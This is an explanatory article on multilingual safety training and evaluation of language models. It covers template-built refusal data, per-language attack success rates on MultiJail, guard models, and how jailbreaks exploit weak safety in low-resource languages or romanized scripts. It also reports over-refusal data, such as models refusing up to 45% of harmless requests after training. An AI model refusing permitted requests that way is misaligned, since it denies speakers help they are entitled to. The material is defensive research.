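Six of MultiJail's ten languages were not in the training data, including the low-resource languages Swahili and Javanese. Training made Qwen more fluent but less safe in these two languages. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. Invalid answers fell by about 10%, and unsafe answers rose correspondingly. Llama became safer, and its rate of unsafe answers fell by 2 to 3 percentage points in each of the two languages. In Javanese, its invalid answers halved and its safe answers increased, so a model can become more fluent without becoming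 less safe.

Aya's results probably differed because it initially answered almost every harmful request, so even clumsy refusals were an improvement. The three chat models already refused most such requests, and further training could damage that behaviour.

### Building requests from templates

Neuwinger and colleagues started with 2,500 harmful English requests from WildGuardMix. They separated the harmful words in a request from the rest before translation, which avoided most refusals by the generating model. Gemma-4-31B wrote the text, and GPT-OSS-120B checked it.

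1. Gemma replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled blanks. A request for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate, for example, becomes a template with blanks for a group, a harmful activity and a victim.
2. GPT-OSS checks that the template makes sense on its own and is faithful to the original.
3. Gemma translates the text around the blanks. GPT-OSS checks the meaning, the blanks and the language, and Gemma repairs any passages that fail.
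4. Gemma writes two paraphrases, which makes three templates for each request in each language.
5. Gemma fills each template up to five times with harmful terms in the target language, and GPT-OSS checks the results.
6. Gemma also fills templates with harmless terms, to produce requests that the model should answer despite their similar wording. Where local people, groups or events fit a template, it writes localized versions too.

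The upper limit on harmful requests from step 5 is easy to work out:

2,500 requests × 44 languages × 3 templates × 5 fills = 1,650,000

The team reached about 94% of this limit, or roughly 1.5 million requests. That is about 35,000 ordinary harmful requests per language, all variations on the same 2,500. More fills give the model more practice at recognising a kind of harm in different words, but add few new kinds of harm. The team also produced about 207,000 requests with harmless fills, some of them borderline, and 97,000 localized harmful ones.

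The team set aside 500 of the 2,500 original requests for testing and used only a small part of the rest for training. It trained Apertus on about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 answers to harmless or borderline requests, and 1.85 million ordinary instructions. It trained Llama and Olmo on a sample of 400,000 examples in the same proportions, including roughly 40,000 refusals, or fewer than 1,000 per language on average. This sample was enough to bring their attack success rates below 3% in the trained languages.

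### Checks that can fail

Nearly all of the translated templates (99.5%) passed, and GPT-OSS rejected only about 1% of the harmful fills. These figures could mean that Gemma writes well in all 44 languages, or that GPT-OSS misses errors in the languages it handles poorly.

The translation check is the most obvious risk. A judge with weak Amharic may recognise that a text is in Amharic without noticing a wrong word. There is no separate grammar check either. The team tried an automatic one, but in German it mostly flagged correct text and sometimes introduced new errors. It would probably do even worse in Amharic.

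The check for harm could fail for the same reason. If both models misunderstand a word, the data will pair a harmless request with a refusal. Even in English, early versions of the judge sometimes described a request as harmful in their reasoning and then gave the opposite verdict, so the team now asks for a separate yes or no on each criterion and uses a program to combine the answers.

Localized requests depend on what Gemma has learned about a place. Gemma generated a list of local groups, events and other references for every language except English and Zulu. Gemini, another Google model, checked the lists, but people reviewed only those in a few languages the team knew. The Swahili list has 19 entries, and five of them account for 77% of the localized fills for Swahili in the WildGuardMix data. The Indonesian and Thai lists have 68 entries each, but the Russian list has only 21, so length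 is only a rough sign of how much Gemma has learned about a place.

Some languages also have fewer harmless examples. Yoruba and Amharic have nearly as many harmful fills as English but fewer than half as many harmless ones. That gives Yoruba about 15 harmful fills for every harmless one and Amharic about 16, compared with about 7 in English. If the training sample has the same imbalance, a model could learn to refuse too readily in these languages.

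Native speakers could catch many of these errors, but the expert check covered ten European languages and Chinese. The average rating for naturalness was 4.43 out of 5. Greek got 3.38 and French 3.64, each from a single rater, so requests can be awkward even in a language with plenty of text.

Training results offer some indirect evidence about the quality of the examples in the other languages. If the Yoruba examples had been nonsense, they probably wouldn't have made Apertus so much safer in Yoruba. But Gemma also wrote the Yoruba test requests, so any mistake it makes consistently would appear in both the training data and the test.

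MultiJail is a better check because native speakers translated its requests. In its three low-resource languages, training Llama on MSafeTemp cut the success rate of attacks by more than half. Two of these languages, Bengali and Swahili, were in the training data, so the examples in them were probably good enough to help. MultiJail has no requests in Yoruba or Amharic.

### Refusing more harmless requests

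The table shows over-refusal and mathematics results, with each cell giving the figure for the released model, then after SFT, then after DPO. Over-refusal is measured on the harmless requests that resemble those in HarmBench. The mathematics test is GSM8K, a set of school word problems in English.

| Model | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, other languages | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
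| Apertus-8B | 20.8% → 10.2% → 6.2% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 33.0% → 16.4% → 7.7% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.8% → 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% → 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10.3% → 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |

Olmo's over-refusal rate barely changed in English, but in other languages it rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after SFT and was still 19.8% after DPO. A developer who tested only in English would have missed the increase.

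Olmo's low initial over-refusal rate was partly a symptom of weak safety. Before training, it gave harmful answers to 21.5% of the harmful requests, so it answered many requests of either kind. Training cut harmful answers by about 19 points and raised over-refusal outside English by 17. Olmo seems to have learned to refuse requests with a certain kind of wording without learning well enough which requests were harmful.

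The other models did not have this problem. Over-refusal fell in both versions of Apertus, in English and in other languages. Outside English, Llama's over-refusal rose slightly on these requests but fell from 7.4% to 2.6% on requests that resemble those in WildGuardMix.

DPO probably helped because of the pairs it used. In 91% of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus, the preferred response was a helpful answer to a harmless or borderline request. The fine-tuned model rarely gave a harmful answer, so there were few pairs about harmful requests.

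Some of the over-refusal after SFT may also be milder than it appears from the figures. Neuwinger and colleagues had another judge model check a sample of answers from Apertus and Llama, and most of the increase after SFT disappeared when they counted only full refusals. Many of the answers were hedged or incomplete instead. The check didn't include Olmo, where the problem was largest.

### Why mathematics got worse

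All four models lost at least 6 points on GSM8K, and Llama lost the most, 15.5 points. Llama's score also fell from 72.0% to 63.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the first Apertus kept its score. Both tests are in English, so they don't show whether the models became worse at helping someone in Yoruba.

Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the general instruction data may be at fault. It carried 73.5% of the weight in SFT, so poor examples in it could do a lot of damage. The team also trained several pretrained models on the safety data alone, and the table gives these models' GSM8K scores.

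| Pretrained model | Before | After SFT on safety data only | After SFT on safety data and general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 49.9% | 44.7% | 45.2% |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 67.6% | 66.8% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 56.3% | not reported |
| Olmo-3 | 75.4% | 80.8% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% | not reported |

Safety data alone clearly lowered the mathematics score only in the first Apertus, where adding the general instructions made almost no further difference. In Apertus 1.5, the general instructions seem to account for nearly all of the loss. The results for the other three models show that safety data doesn't necessarily lower the score.

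But new training has less to erase in a model that has only been pretrained. Llama scored 56.0% after pretraining, and Meta's later training raised its score to 84.0%. The new training erased more than half of that gain, and narrower training might have caused some of the same loss. Zhang and colleagues used no general instructions, yet their training lowered GSM8K scores by almost 8 points for Llama-3-8B and almost 5 for Qwen3-8B.

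The general instructions therefore probably explain part of Llama's loss, but we can't tell how much from these experiments. Training one copy of the released Llama on only the general instructions and another on only the safety data would help separate their effects. Leaving the general instructions out also has a drawback. On a test of following instructions, the pretrained Apertus scored 67.8% after SFT with them and 46.8% without.

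### Whether poor data is better than none

For a model that hardly ever refuses, even poor safety data seems much better than none. Aya's safety training relied on machine translation, but the share of its answers to harmful requests in Zulu that GPT-4 judged harmful still fell from 65% to no more than about 10%. The flawed Latvian data in RefusEU also made the 8B model much safer.

Poor safety data can make a model that already refuses harmful requests less safe. Training on the unfiltered answers from o1-mini quadrupled Gemma's rate of unsafe answers. In a language that the model barely understands, the data may have almost no effect, as with the machine-translated Kamba and Igbo examples for Llama 2. The safest course is to compare the model before and after training in each language, on both harmless and harmful requests, and to leave out data that makes it worse.

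Filtering translated training data can matter more than its volume, at least in Hindi. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Paul and colleagues translated preference data into Hindi with a large language model, filtered the translations for quality, and used them for SFT and DPO. Training on 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. Lemofouet and colleagues describe this result as "alignment performance" and give no separate result for safety. Hindi also has far more text than Yoruba or Amharic, so the finding may not apply to those languages.

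The distillation study directly tested how filtering affects safety. Simple refusals made up only 57% of the teacher's answers, yet all three models were safer after training on them than after training on all the answers. However, this filter selected answers by style and wasn't designed to find bad translations.

A filter for bad translations works only if the model judging them is good at the language. Many models can assess Hindi well, but one that is poor at Amharic may keep bad examples and discard good ones. For Amharic, a few hundred examples checked by native speakers might therefore be more useful than thousands of extra fills. A few dozen examples were enough for the classifier that Aziz and colleagues used to adjust refusals, although they didn't retrain the model itself.

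## What developers cover, and what they do about the remaining languages

Safety data costs money to make and check in every language, and most developers report little of this work outside English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at the leading models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and found 24 with a published technical report. Twenty of these models supported many languages, but the developers of only five reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Developers may do more than they report, and newer models have since replaced the ones in this count.

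### Safety research is mostly about English

Developers take many of their methods and tests from published research, which has a similar imbalance. Yong and colleagues searched five years of papers from the main language processing conferences and workshops and found about 220 on language model safety.

| Year | English only | Other or several languages | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
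| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

About 78% of the papers over the five years dealt only with English. That share hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, and there are too few papers from earlier years to show a trend. Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap, and the difference in the number of papers did grow from 5 to 83, but the whole field was also growing very quickly.

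Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages, too many to examine any of them closely. The imbalance was greatest in research on alignment and jailbreaking, the two topics closest to safety tuning.

Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mention that they are about English, whereas all the other papers name their languages. A developer who reads that a method halves harmful answers could easily assume that it does so in every language.

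The survey covers one group of conferences and only papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. It also ends in 2024, and most training experiments on language coverage are more recent, so the English-only share may be lower now.

### Meta's supported languages

Meta listed eight supported languages for Llama 3.1 in its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) and stated that it had not done safety tuning for any others. Other companies could fine-tune the model for more languages, but they were then responsible for making its use in those languages safe.

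For Llama 4, Meta (2025) raised the number of supported languages to 12: Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Pretraining covered 200 languages, so 94% of them were unsupported, including very widely spoken ones such as Chinese, Russian and Bengali. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama 4's image understanding is for English only, so the other 11 languages are supported only for text.

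Llama 4 may still reply in a language that is "out of scope". Meta suggests a system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives the model before users write to it) for Llama 4. In it, Meta names the 12 languages but also tells the model to reply in whatever language the user writes in. A person who writes in Swahili will therefore probably get a reply in Swahili, if the model can write one.

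People also use models in languages outside such lists. Yong and colleagues point out that Meta published red-teaming results for Llama 3 in only eight languages, six of them high-resource, and that other developers then adapted the model for Indonesian, which wasn't one of the eight. Meta added Indonesian to the supported languages with Llama 4.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, its newer open model, in August 2026. The overview in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* mentions training data from more than 100 languages but doesn't name them. Meta describes the main safety tests by type of risk, such as privacy or harmful content, and not by language. This is less useful than the Llama 4 list for finding out whether Meta has done any safety work in, say, Tagalog.

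### What the disclosures cover

The table compares three of Meta's models with Apertus 1.5.

| Model | Languages claimed | Languages in the safety data | Languages in the safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 supported | The 8 supported, by implication | 8 in published red-teaming results |
| Llama 4 (2025) | 12 supported, 200 in pretraining | Not named in the model card | Not named in the model card |
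| Muse Glimmer (2026) | More than 100 in training | Not named in the overview | Not named in the summary of tests |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | More than 1,000 in pretraining | English in the smaller model's last stage | 1 to 8, depending on the test |

For Llama 4, Meta mentions multilingual specialists on its red team and multilingual tests for child safety. It does not name the languages, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the safety work covered all 12 supported languages, or any others.

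Safety work can lag far behind other multilingual work, even in an unusually open project such as Apertus. Of the 3.7 million examples Xu and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning, about 26% came from multilingual instruction datasets and only about 0.4% were safety examples. The team tested the model's knowledge in up to 45 languages and its translation in more than 100. But its HarmBench and over-refusal tests were only in English, its test of toxic text covered seven languages, and its widest safety test covered eight.

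Part of the reason may be that a program can mark multiple-choice questions in any language, while a person or a model has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't evaluated the model's quality in the many smaller languages in its pretraining data.

The new Apertus models did better than the first ones on HarmBench but worse on the test in seven languages. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate on a version of HarmBench that includes jailbreaks fell from 35.2% to 26.5%, while the share of toxic continuations in the seven-language test rose from 4.7% to 7.9%. The larger model showed the same pattern. Toxicity also rose slightly on a separate English test, from 0.2% to 0.5%, so the increase may not be due to language.

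The Apertus team also tested its models by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. It chose Serbian because it is a low-resource language with a different alphabet and many speakers in Switzerland. The models consistently warned users about harmful health advice in the other four languages but not in Serbian, and they refused requests about weapons less often in Serbian. The team decided that these weaknesses were not serious enough to stop the release. Serbian has far more digital text than Yoruba or Zulu, so the models may well do worse in many of the languages nobody tested. Joint testing by governments can cover some of those languages.

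Better safety data now exists for some of these languages. The data from Neuwinger and colleagues includes Serbian. It came out in the same month as the Apertus 1.5 report, too late for the released model, but a future version could use it.

### Warning people or refusing to answer

A developer's easiest option for languages left out of the safety data is to warn people. Yong and colleagues recommend that developers state which languages have had no safety training, so that speakers can decide whether to use the model and press for improvements.

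Such a warning mainly helps companies that build on the model. For example, a small company that wants to make a health app in Swahili might read that the model has had no Swahili safety training. It can then choose another model or do the training itself. The app's users will probably never see the warning.

The warning also leaves the company with a hard job. It faces the same shortage of Swahili safety data as Meta and probably has much less money, although it may know the language better. Adapting the model could weaken its existing safety. Yong and colleagues list this as an open question, and the distillation experiments with o1-mini's answers showed that even extra safety training can make a model less safe.

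A warning doesn't stop anyone who has downloaded the weights from using the model in an unsupported language. Meta explains in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what people ask a downloaded Llama model or what the model answers. It therefore cannot tell when someone is using an unsupported language. The same is true of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer with no network connection.

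A developer that runs its own service can also detect the language of each request and, if it hasn't tested the model in that language, refuse to answer or ask the person to switch to one it has tested. This makes attacks harder because it blocks requests in the languages with the weakest safety training.

A system that refuses every request in untested languages also refuses all the harmless ones. A Hausa speaker who also knows French can switch languages, but someone who speaks only Hausa can't use the service at all. The developer could instead refuse only requests on dangerous topics, but the system would then have to recognise those topics in Hausa, which it may be unable to do.

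Detecting a request's language can be hard. Yong and colleagues cite research in which models were safe when people wrote Arabic in its standard script, but not when they wrote it in Latin letters, as many Arabic speakers do online. A language detector could mistake such text for another language. People also switch between languages within a sentence, so assigning one language to each request doesn't fit how they write.

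### Translating requests and using guard models

The developer could also translate each request into English and have an English guard model check the translation. If the guard model finds nothing harmful, the original request goes to the chat model. The service can check the answer the same way before the user sees it. This could protect users in any language the translator handles well, without requiring anyone to write safety data in those languages.

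Some indirect evidence suggests that this would help. The self-distillation method of Qin and colleagues relies on a model refusing a harmful request in Bengali more often when the prompt also includes the request in English. But that experiment used reliable English versions, whereas a live service has to translate whatever people write. Its translations will be worst in the languages with the least text, where the chat model's own safety is often weakest too.

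Even a correct translation can hide that a text is harmful. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which some people in South-East Asia use as an insult for Asians who they think have adopted Western values. An English guard model will probably interpret the word as the fruit. The guard model might also block a compliment, because one Chinese word is literally vulgar but can also be praise for a very talented person.

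A multilingual guard model avoids the translation step. Meta released one, Llama Guard 3, alongside Llama 3.1. In NVIDIA's CultureGuard experiment, guard models gained little from training data in more than four languages, but the tests included no African languages. Lucas and colleagues found that guard models were much less accurate even in dialects of English, so a guard model can have the same gaps as the chat model it is meant to protect.

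False alarms are another problem. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests a month in Hausa, of which 1,000 are harmful. The chat model answers 10% of the harmful ones. The developer adds a guard model that catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| | Without the guard model | With the guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 100 | 20 |
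| Harmless requests blocked by the guard model | 0 | 49,950 |

The guard model prevents 80 harmful answers and blocks almost 50,000 harmless requests, or about 620 for each harmful answer it prevents. If the developer can cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, that ratio falls to about 62. The figure of 80 depends on the two models failing on different requests. If both have trouble with the same Hausa words, the guard model will prevent fewer harmful answers.

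A guard model protects people only where someone runs it, and anyone who downloads an open model's weights can leave the guard model out. A company that hosts its model can therefore use a good guard model to make up for some missing safety data, while a developer of open models has to rely much more on what the model itself has learned. For Llama 4, Meta evaluated systems that combined the chat model with Llama Guard 3, so those results may not hold for the chat model alone.

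### Who decides what is harmful

With all these measures, the developer still decides what the model should refuse. One objection to simply adding languages is that safety data in a language doesn't give its speakers a say in this. A developer could translate English requests into Hausa, have another model write the refusals, and call Hausa covered without asking a Hausa speaker what is harmful.

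Yong and colleagues note that content can be harmless in one culture and deeply offensive in another. They propose that researchers work with linguists and cultural anthropologists on a set of principles for each culture, use a language model to write training examples from them, and have native speakers check both the principles and the examples.

Apertus gives speakers another way to have a say. Its developers publish a charter of the values they want the model to follow. Xu and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model and disagrees with a principle can see what to change and then retrain the model.

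The smaller model's last training stage gives an idea of what that would take. The model answers a prompt, and a judge model compares the answer with the charter and suggests improvements. Training then moves the model towards the answer it would have given if it had seen those suggestions. Nobody had to write example answers. The stage ran for two hours on 128 processors, about 0.1% of the computing time the team spent on the main stages of the model's additional pretraining.

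A group of Hausa speakers could therefore write its own charter and apply it to Apertus with fairly little computing. Finding a judge model that understands Hausa well enough might be harder. The team also tested the model's adherence to the charter in only one language, so it is unclear how well this training would work in Hausa. Speakers can't retrain a model if its developer keeps the weights private.

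The usual reply to the objection is that people need protection while consultation is under way. The Aya project took a year just to collect ordinary requests and answers, and agreeing on what is harmful is probably more difficult. In the meantime, a Hausa speaker may get dangerous medical advice from a model that would have refused to give it in English.

This reply is convincing for harms that people almost everywhere recognise, such as instructions for making a bomb. Few Hausa speakers would want a developer to wait for a consultation before teaching a model to refuse those. The reply is much weaker for insults, politics, religion or sex, where a rule written in California or Zurich might block speech that is normal in Kano, or allow something that people there find seriously harmful. A developer could add refusals for the first group now and consult speakers before adding any for the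 second, though some requests, such as questions about abortion, will be hard to assign to either group.

The temporary rules could also become permanent, because once a developer lists Hausa as covered, it has less reason to spend money on consulting Hausa speakers. This would be easier to notice if developers published who wrote and checked the safety data in each language.

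## Measuring safety in each language: what a single failure rate hides

In 2026, two teams tested the same released model, Llama-3.1-8B, on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. Miao and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 34.9%, while Neuwinger and colleagues reported 3.3%. The table lists the differences between the two tests.

| | Miao and colleagues | Neuwinger and colleagues |
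|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate | 34.9% | 3.3% |
| Languages in the average | English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali, Swahili | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
| Rate in English | 14.6% | 1.6% |
| Judge model | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B |
| Method of generating answers | Not stated | One answer per request, always taking the likeliest next token |

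The tests may also have differed in the system prompt, the maximum length of an answer and the treatment of unusable answers.

The choice of languages explains little of the gap. The second team's published averages for groups of three languages imply that its figure for the other team's five languages is at most about 6%. The results in English differ just as much, although both teams used the same untranslated requests. Llama gave harmful answers to about 46 of the 315 requests in one test and 5 in the other.

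The remaining possible causes are the judge and the answers themselves. In a check by Miao and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with another judge model, Llama Guard 3, on 97% of English answers, which suggests that GPT-4o isn't unusually strict. GPT-OSS-Safeguard isn't especially lenient either, since it rated about 16% of the same Llama model's answers to translated HarmBench requests as harmful. The two teams therefore probably also got different answers from Llama, perhaps because they used different settings. Confirming this would require running both judges on both sets of answers.

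Neither figure is a good estimate of how unsafe Llama is in general. Each is more useful for comparing results within its own paper, such as those from before and after training. Neuwinger and colleagues warn that their MultiJail figures cannot be compared with published ones.

Averages also depend on which languages are included, even with the same judge. For the same Llama model, Miao and colleagues' average was 31.9% over 12 languages and 34.9% over five. Leaving out English would raise the five-language average to 40.0%.

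An average can also differ greatly from the rate in a single language. Qin and colleagues reported an average of 21.7% for Qwen3-8B over MultiJail's ten languages, but the rate was 94.9% in Swahili and averaged about 13.5% in the other nine. Most of the Swahili figure probably comes from invalid answers, which the team counts as successful attacks. In the distillation experiments with o1-mini's answers, where invalid answers were counted separately, the same model's rate was 5.7%.

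### Separating the causes of a failure

A harmful answer in Swahili can have several causes. The model may be unsafe in every language, or the request may be hard to refuse in any language. Models in general may do worse in Swahili, or there may be a problem with this particular request in Swahili.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues estimated these causes separately. They adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses exam results to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here, the students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is:

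P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. A safe answer is more likely when the model's safety (θ + δ) is high compared with the difficulty of the request (β + γ + τ). Four of the quantities correspond to the four causes:

- θ is the model's general safety, with English as the reference.
- β is how hard the request is to refuse in English.
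- γ is how much harder it is to refuse requests in a given language, across all models and requests.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one request in one language, after allowing for everything else.

The other two are adjustments. δ is how much safer or less safe a model is in a given language than its English results would predict. α is how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, γ, δ and τ are zero.

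The table shows an invented example with α set to 1.

| Situation | θ | δ | β | γ | τ | Safety minus difficulty | Chance of an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request in English | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| All models do worse in language X | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Only this model does worse in X | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Only this request is harder in X | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27% |

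The chance of an unsafe answer in X is 27% in all three cases, but the developer should respond differently to each. If all models do worse in X, the language may have too little text or safety data in general. If only this model does worse, the developer should look at its own training. If only one request is harder, the developer should first check its translation.

Telling these cases apart requires testing many models on many requests. A developer that tests only its own model cannot separate γ from δ.

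Even with many models, γ and τ are hard to separate, because raising τ by 1 for every request in a language has the same effect as raising γ by 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that seemed to behave most alike across languages and kept τ close to zero for those. They also assumed that τ is small for most other requests, with a few large exceptions.

In simulations that resembled the real data and had known right answers, between 3% and 27% of the requests the method chose were unsuitable, compared with 10% to 50% for a random choice. But the method did worse than a random choice in simulations where half of all requests were harder outside English and none were easier. The estimates for a whole language therefore depend partly on an assumption that nobody can fully check.

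The formula also gives each model a single safety score for all kinds of harm. A single score fits the MultiJail results well, because models that refused one kind of harmful request mostly refused the others too. The fit was only borderline on XSafety, another multilingual collection of prompts.

### Models that do worst in English

The team tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families at up to four settings each, mainly to vary how random the answers were. Each of the 61 resulting configurations answered 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, about 1.9 million in total.

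All 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones did worst in English, 22 in total. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, so this count overstates the number of different models. With one setting per model, six of the 16 models did worst in English.

Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The Bengali rate may have been lower because Grok didn't understand the requests, so another model checked its answers for signs of this, such as replies in an unrelated language. It found them in about 2% of Grok's answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Without those answers, the unsafe rate in English was still at least 6 percentage points higher than in any of the three languages.

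MultiJail's requests were first written in English, so they may be best at drawing unsafe answers in English. Zhang and colleagues doubt this explanation because it should affect all models, yet GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. On both MultiJail and XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but eight Grok configurations did so only on MultiJail and eight GPT configurations only on XSafety. Whether a model is least safe in English therefore seems to depend partly on the test.

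Translation errors explain some of the most extreme results. In Bengali, a request about how to hot-wire a car became one about how to warm up a car. Only 43% of the answers counted as safe, but many of the "unsafe" ones may just have been advice about warming up a car. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they checked in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, even though native translators had produced them. Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so better translations would fix a few badly distorted requests but leave most differences between languages.

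Ranking the configurations by θ instead of by their overall failure rate moved 43% of them by at least ten places. Migone's ranking of ten models in 79 languages was similarly unstable. The two rankings of the configurations differ partly because θ describes a model's safety in English, while the failure rate covers all ten languages. The rankings agreed much more closely when the team compared them within a single language, using θ + δ.

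### Predicting results in an untested language

If the formula could predict safety in a new language, developers might not need to test every language. To check whether it could, the team left out all the results for one language, estimated the formula from the other nine, and predicted which answers in the missing language would be safe. It then repeated the test for other languages.

The average AUC was 0.875, so the formula ranked a random safe answer above a random unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Using only each model's average failure rate in the other languages gave an AUC of 0.701.

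This is a good result, but it doesn't show that developers can skip testing in a new language. The formula can't estimate γ, δ or τ for a language without data from it, and including τ made no difference to the AUC. The predictions rest on which models are generally safer and which requests are generally harder to refuse. They can correctly identify the requests most likely to fail and still be badly wrong about how many will.

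The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, each request's average failure rate over the other languages. Simply combining that rate with each model's average might do nearly as well as the formula.

The formula may therefore be most useful for deciding what to test first. A developer who can afford only a few Yoruba translations could start with the requests where the formula predicts the model is most likely to fail. The developer would still have to run them in Yoruba to find out how safe the model is.

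### What to report for each language

Most developers won't have data from dozens of models, but they can still publish more than a failure rate. A report for each language needs at least four measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, out of all answers and out of usable answers | Relying on an average over several languages |
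| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests refused, using requests worded like the harmful ones | Treating a model that refuses almost everything as a good one |
| Unusable answers | Share of answers that are unintelligible, off topic or cut off | Mistaking poor understanding for safety |
| Judge agreement | Agreement between the judge model, a second judge and human raters on answers in that language | Mistaking the judge's errors for the model's |

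*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), a study of the EU's official languages, is an early example of combining such measures. It tested both harmful and harmless requests and used a judge model to classify the answers as accepted, rejected or unclear. Unclear answers counted as neither successful attacks nor refusals.

### Low attack success without refusals

Neuwinger and colleagues also ran MultiJail on the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Its attack success rate outside English was 4.0%, close to the released chat model's 3.3%. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, its rate was slightly lower than the chat model's, at 3.5% against 4.3%. But more than half of its replies reached the length limit, so it was probably producing a lot of useless text. Without a count of unusable answers, a reader could conclude that Llama's safety training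 had achieved almost nothing.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers in a language, of which 80 are unintelligible and 3 are harmful. The attack success rate is 3% of all answers but 15% of the 20 usable ones. The first figure describes the model's current risk, while the second is a better warning of what might happen if the model becomes more fluent without getting better at refusing. The two can differ widely. In Amharic, the first Apertus model's rate was 4.9% of all answers and 31.8% of usable ones.

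The share of unusable answers varies widely between models. It was 0.7% across the 61 commercial configurations, but 87% for Qwen3-8B in Swahili in the distillation experiments. Zhang and colleagues' statistical approach treats unusable answers as missing data. This makes little difference for the commercial models, but it would leave only about an eighth of Qwen's Swahili answers to judge the model by.

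### The cost of refusing almost everything

In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to at most 0.5% of the translated requests from either HarmBench or WildGuardMix. But it also refused 31.8% of the harmless requests that resemble those in HarmBench and 45.1% of the harmless requests that resemble those in WildGuardMix.

The likely reason is that GPT-OSS has a low threshold for refusing. The harmless requests are worded almost like the harmful ones, so a model that reacts to the general wording will refuse both. Weak language skills are not the main cause, since it refused 42.6% of the harmless WildGuardMix requests even in English. In Amharic it refused fewer of them (25.5%), but it gave harmful answers on HarmBench more often than on average (2.3%).

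Results for individual languages can also change how we judge successful training. The next table compares the released models with the versions trained on MSafeTemp.

| Model and language | Harmful answers, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, French | 4.8% | 1.1% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| Apertus-8B, Yoruba | 26.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba | 20.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 14.7% |
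| Olmo-3-7B, Swahili | 20.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 45.1% |

After training, Apertus resisted attacks about equally well in French and Yoruba, but it refused far more harmless requests in Yoruba, so Yoruba speakers benefited much less from the training. This fits the shortage of harmless Yoruba examples in the data, but the Yoruba figures are uncertain because each trained model had at least one language with fewer than 30 usable answers to harmless requests. Olmo refused harmless requests even more often in Swahili, although Swahili was not short of harmless examples compared with most languages with little text.

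### Harmless requests that may not be harmless

Over-refusal rates are meaningful only if the requests labelled harmless really are harmless. Experts who checked the labels for Neuwinger and colleagues accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They rejected 19% of the "harmless" labels, were unsure about 12%, and skipped the rest. Some thought that a fictional or toned-down request still had a harmful purpose.

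Some of GPT-OSS's refusals may therefore have been correct. If 19% of the "harmless" requests were actually harmful and GPT-OSS refused all of them, its true over-refusal rate would be about 16% on the requests that resemble HarmBench and 32% on those that resemble WildGuardMix, both still high.

The disputes also make it hard to compare languages. The raters accepted nearly every label in English and German, but only about 53% of the "harmless" labels in the other nine languages together. With only one or two raters per language, we can't tell whether translation made some requests more harmful or the English and German raters were just less strict. If the labels really are worse outside English, a model could appear to refuse too much in Bulgarian when it was right to refuse.

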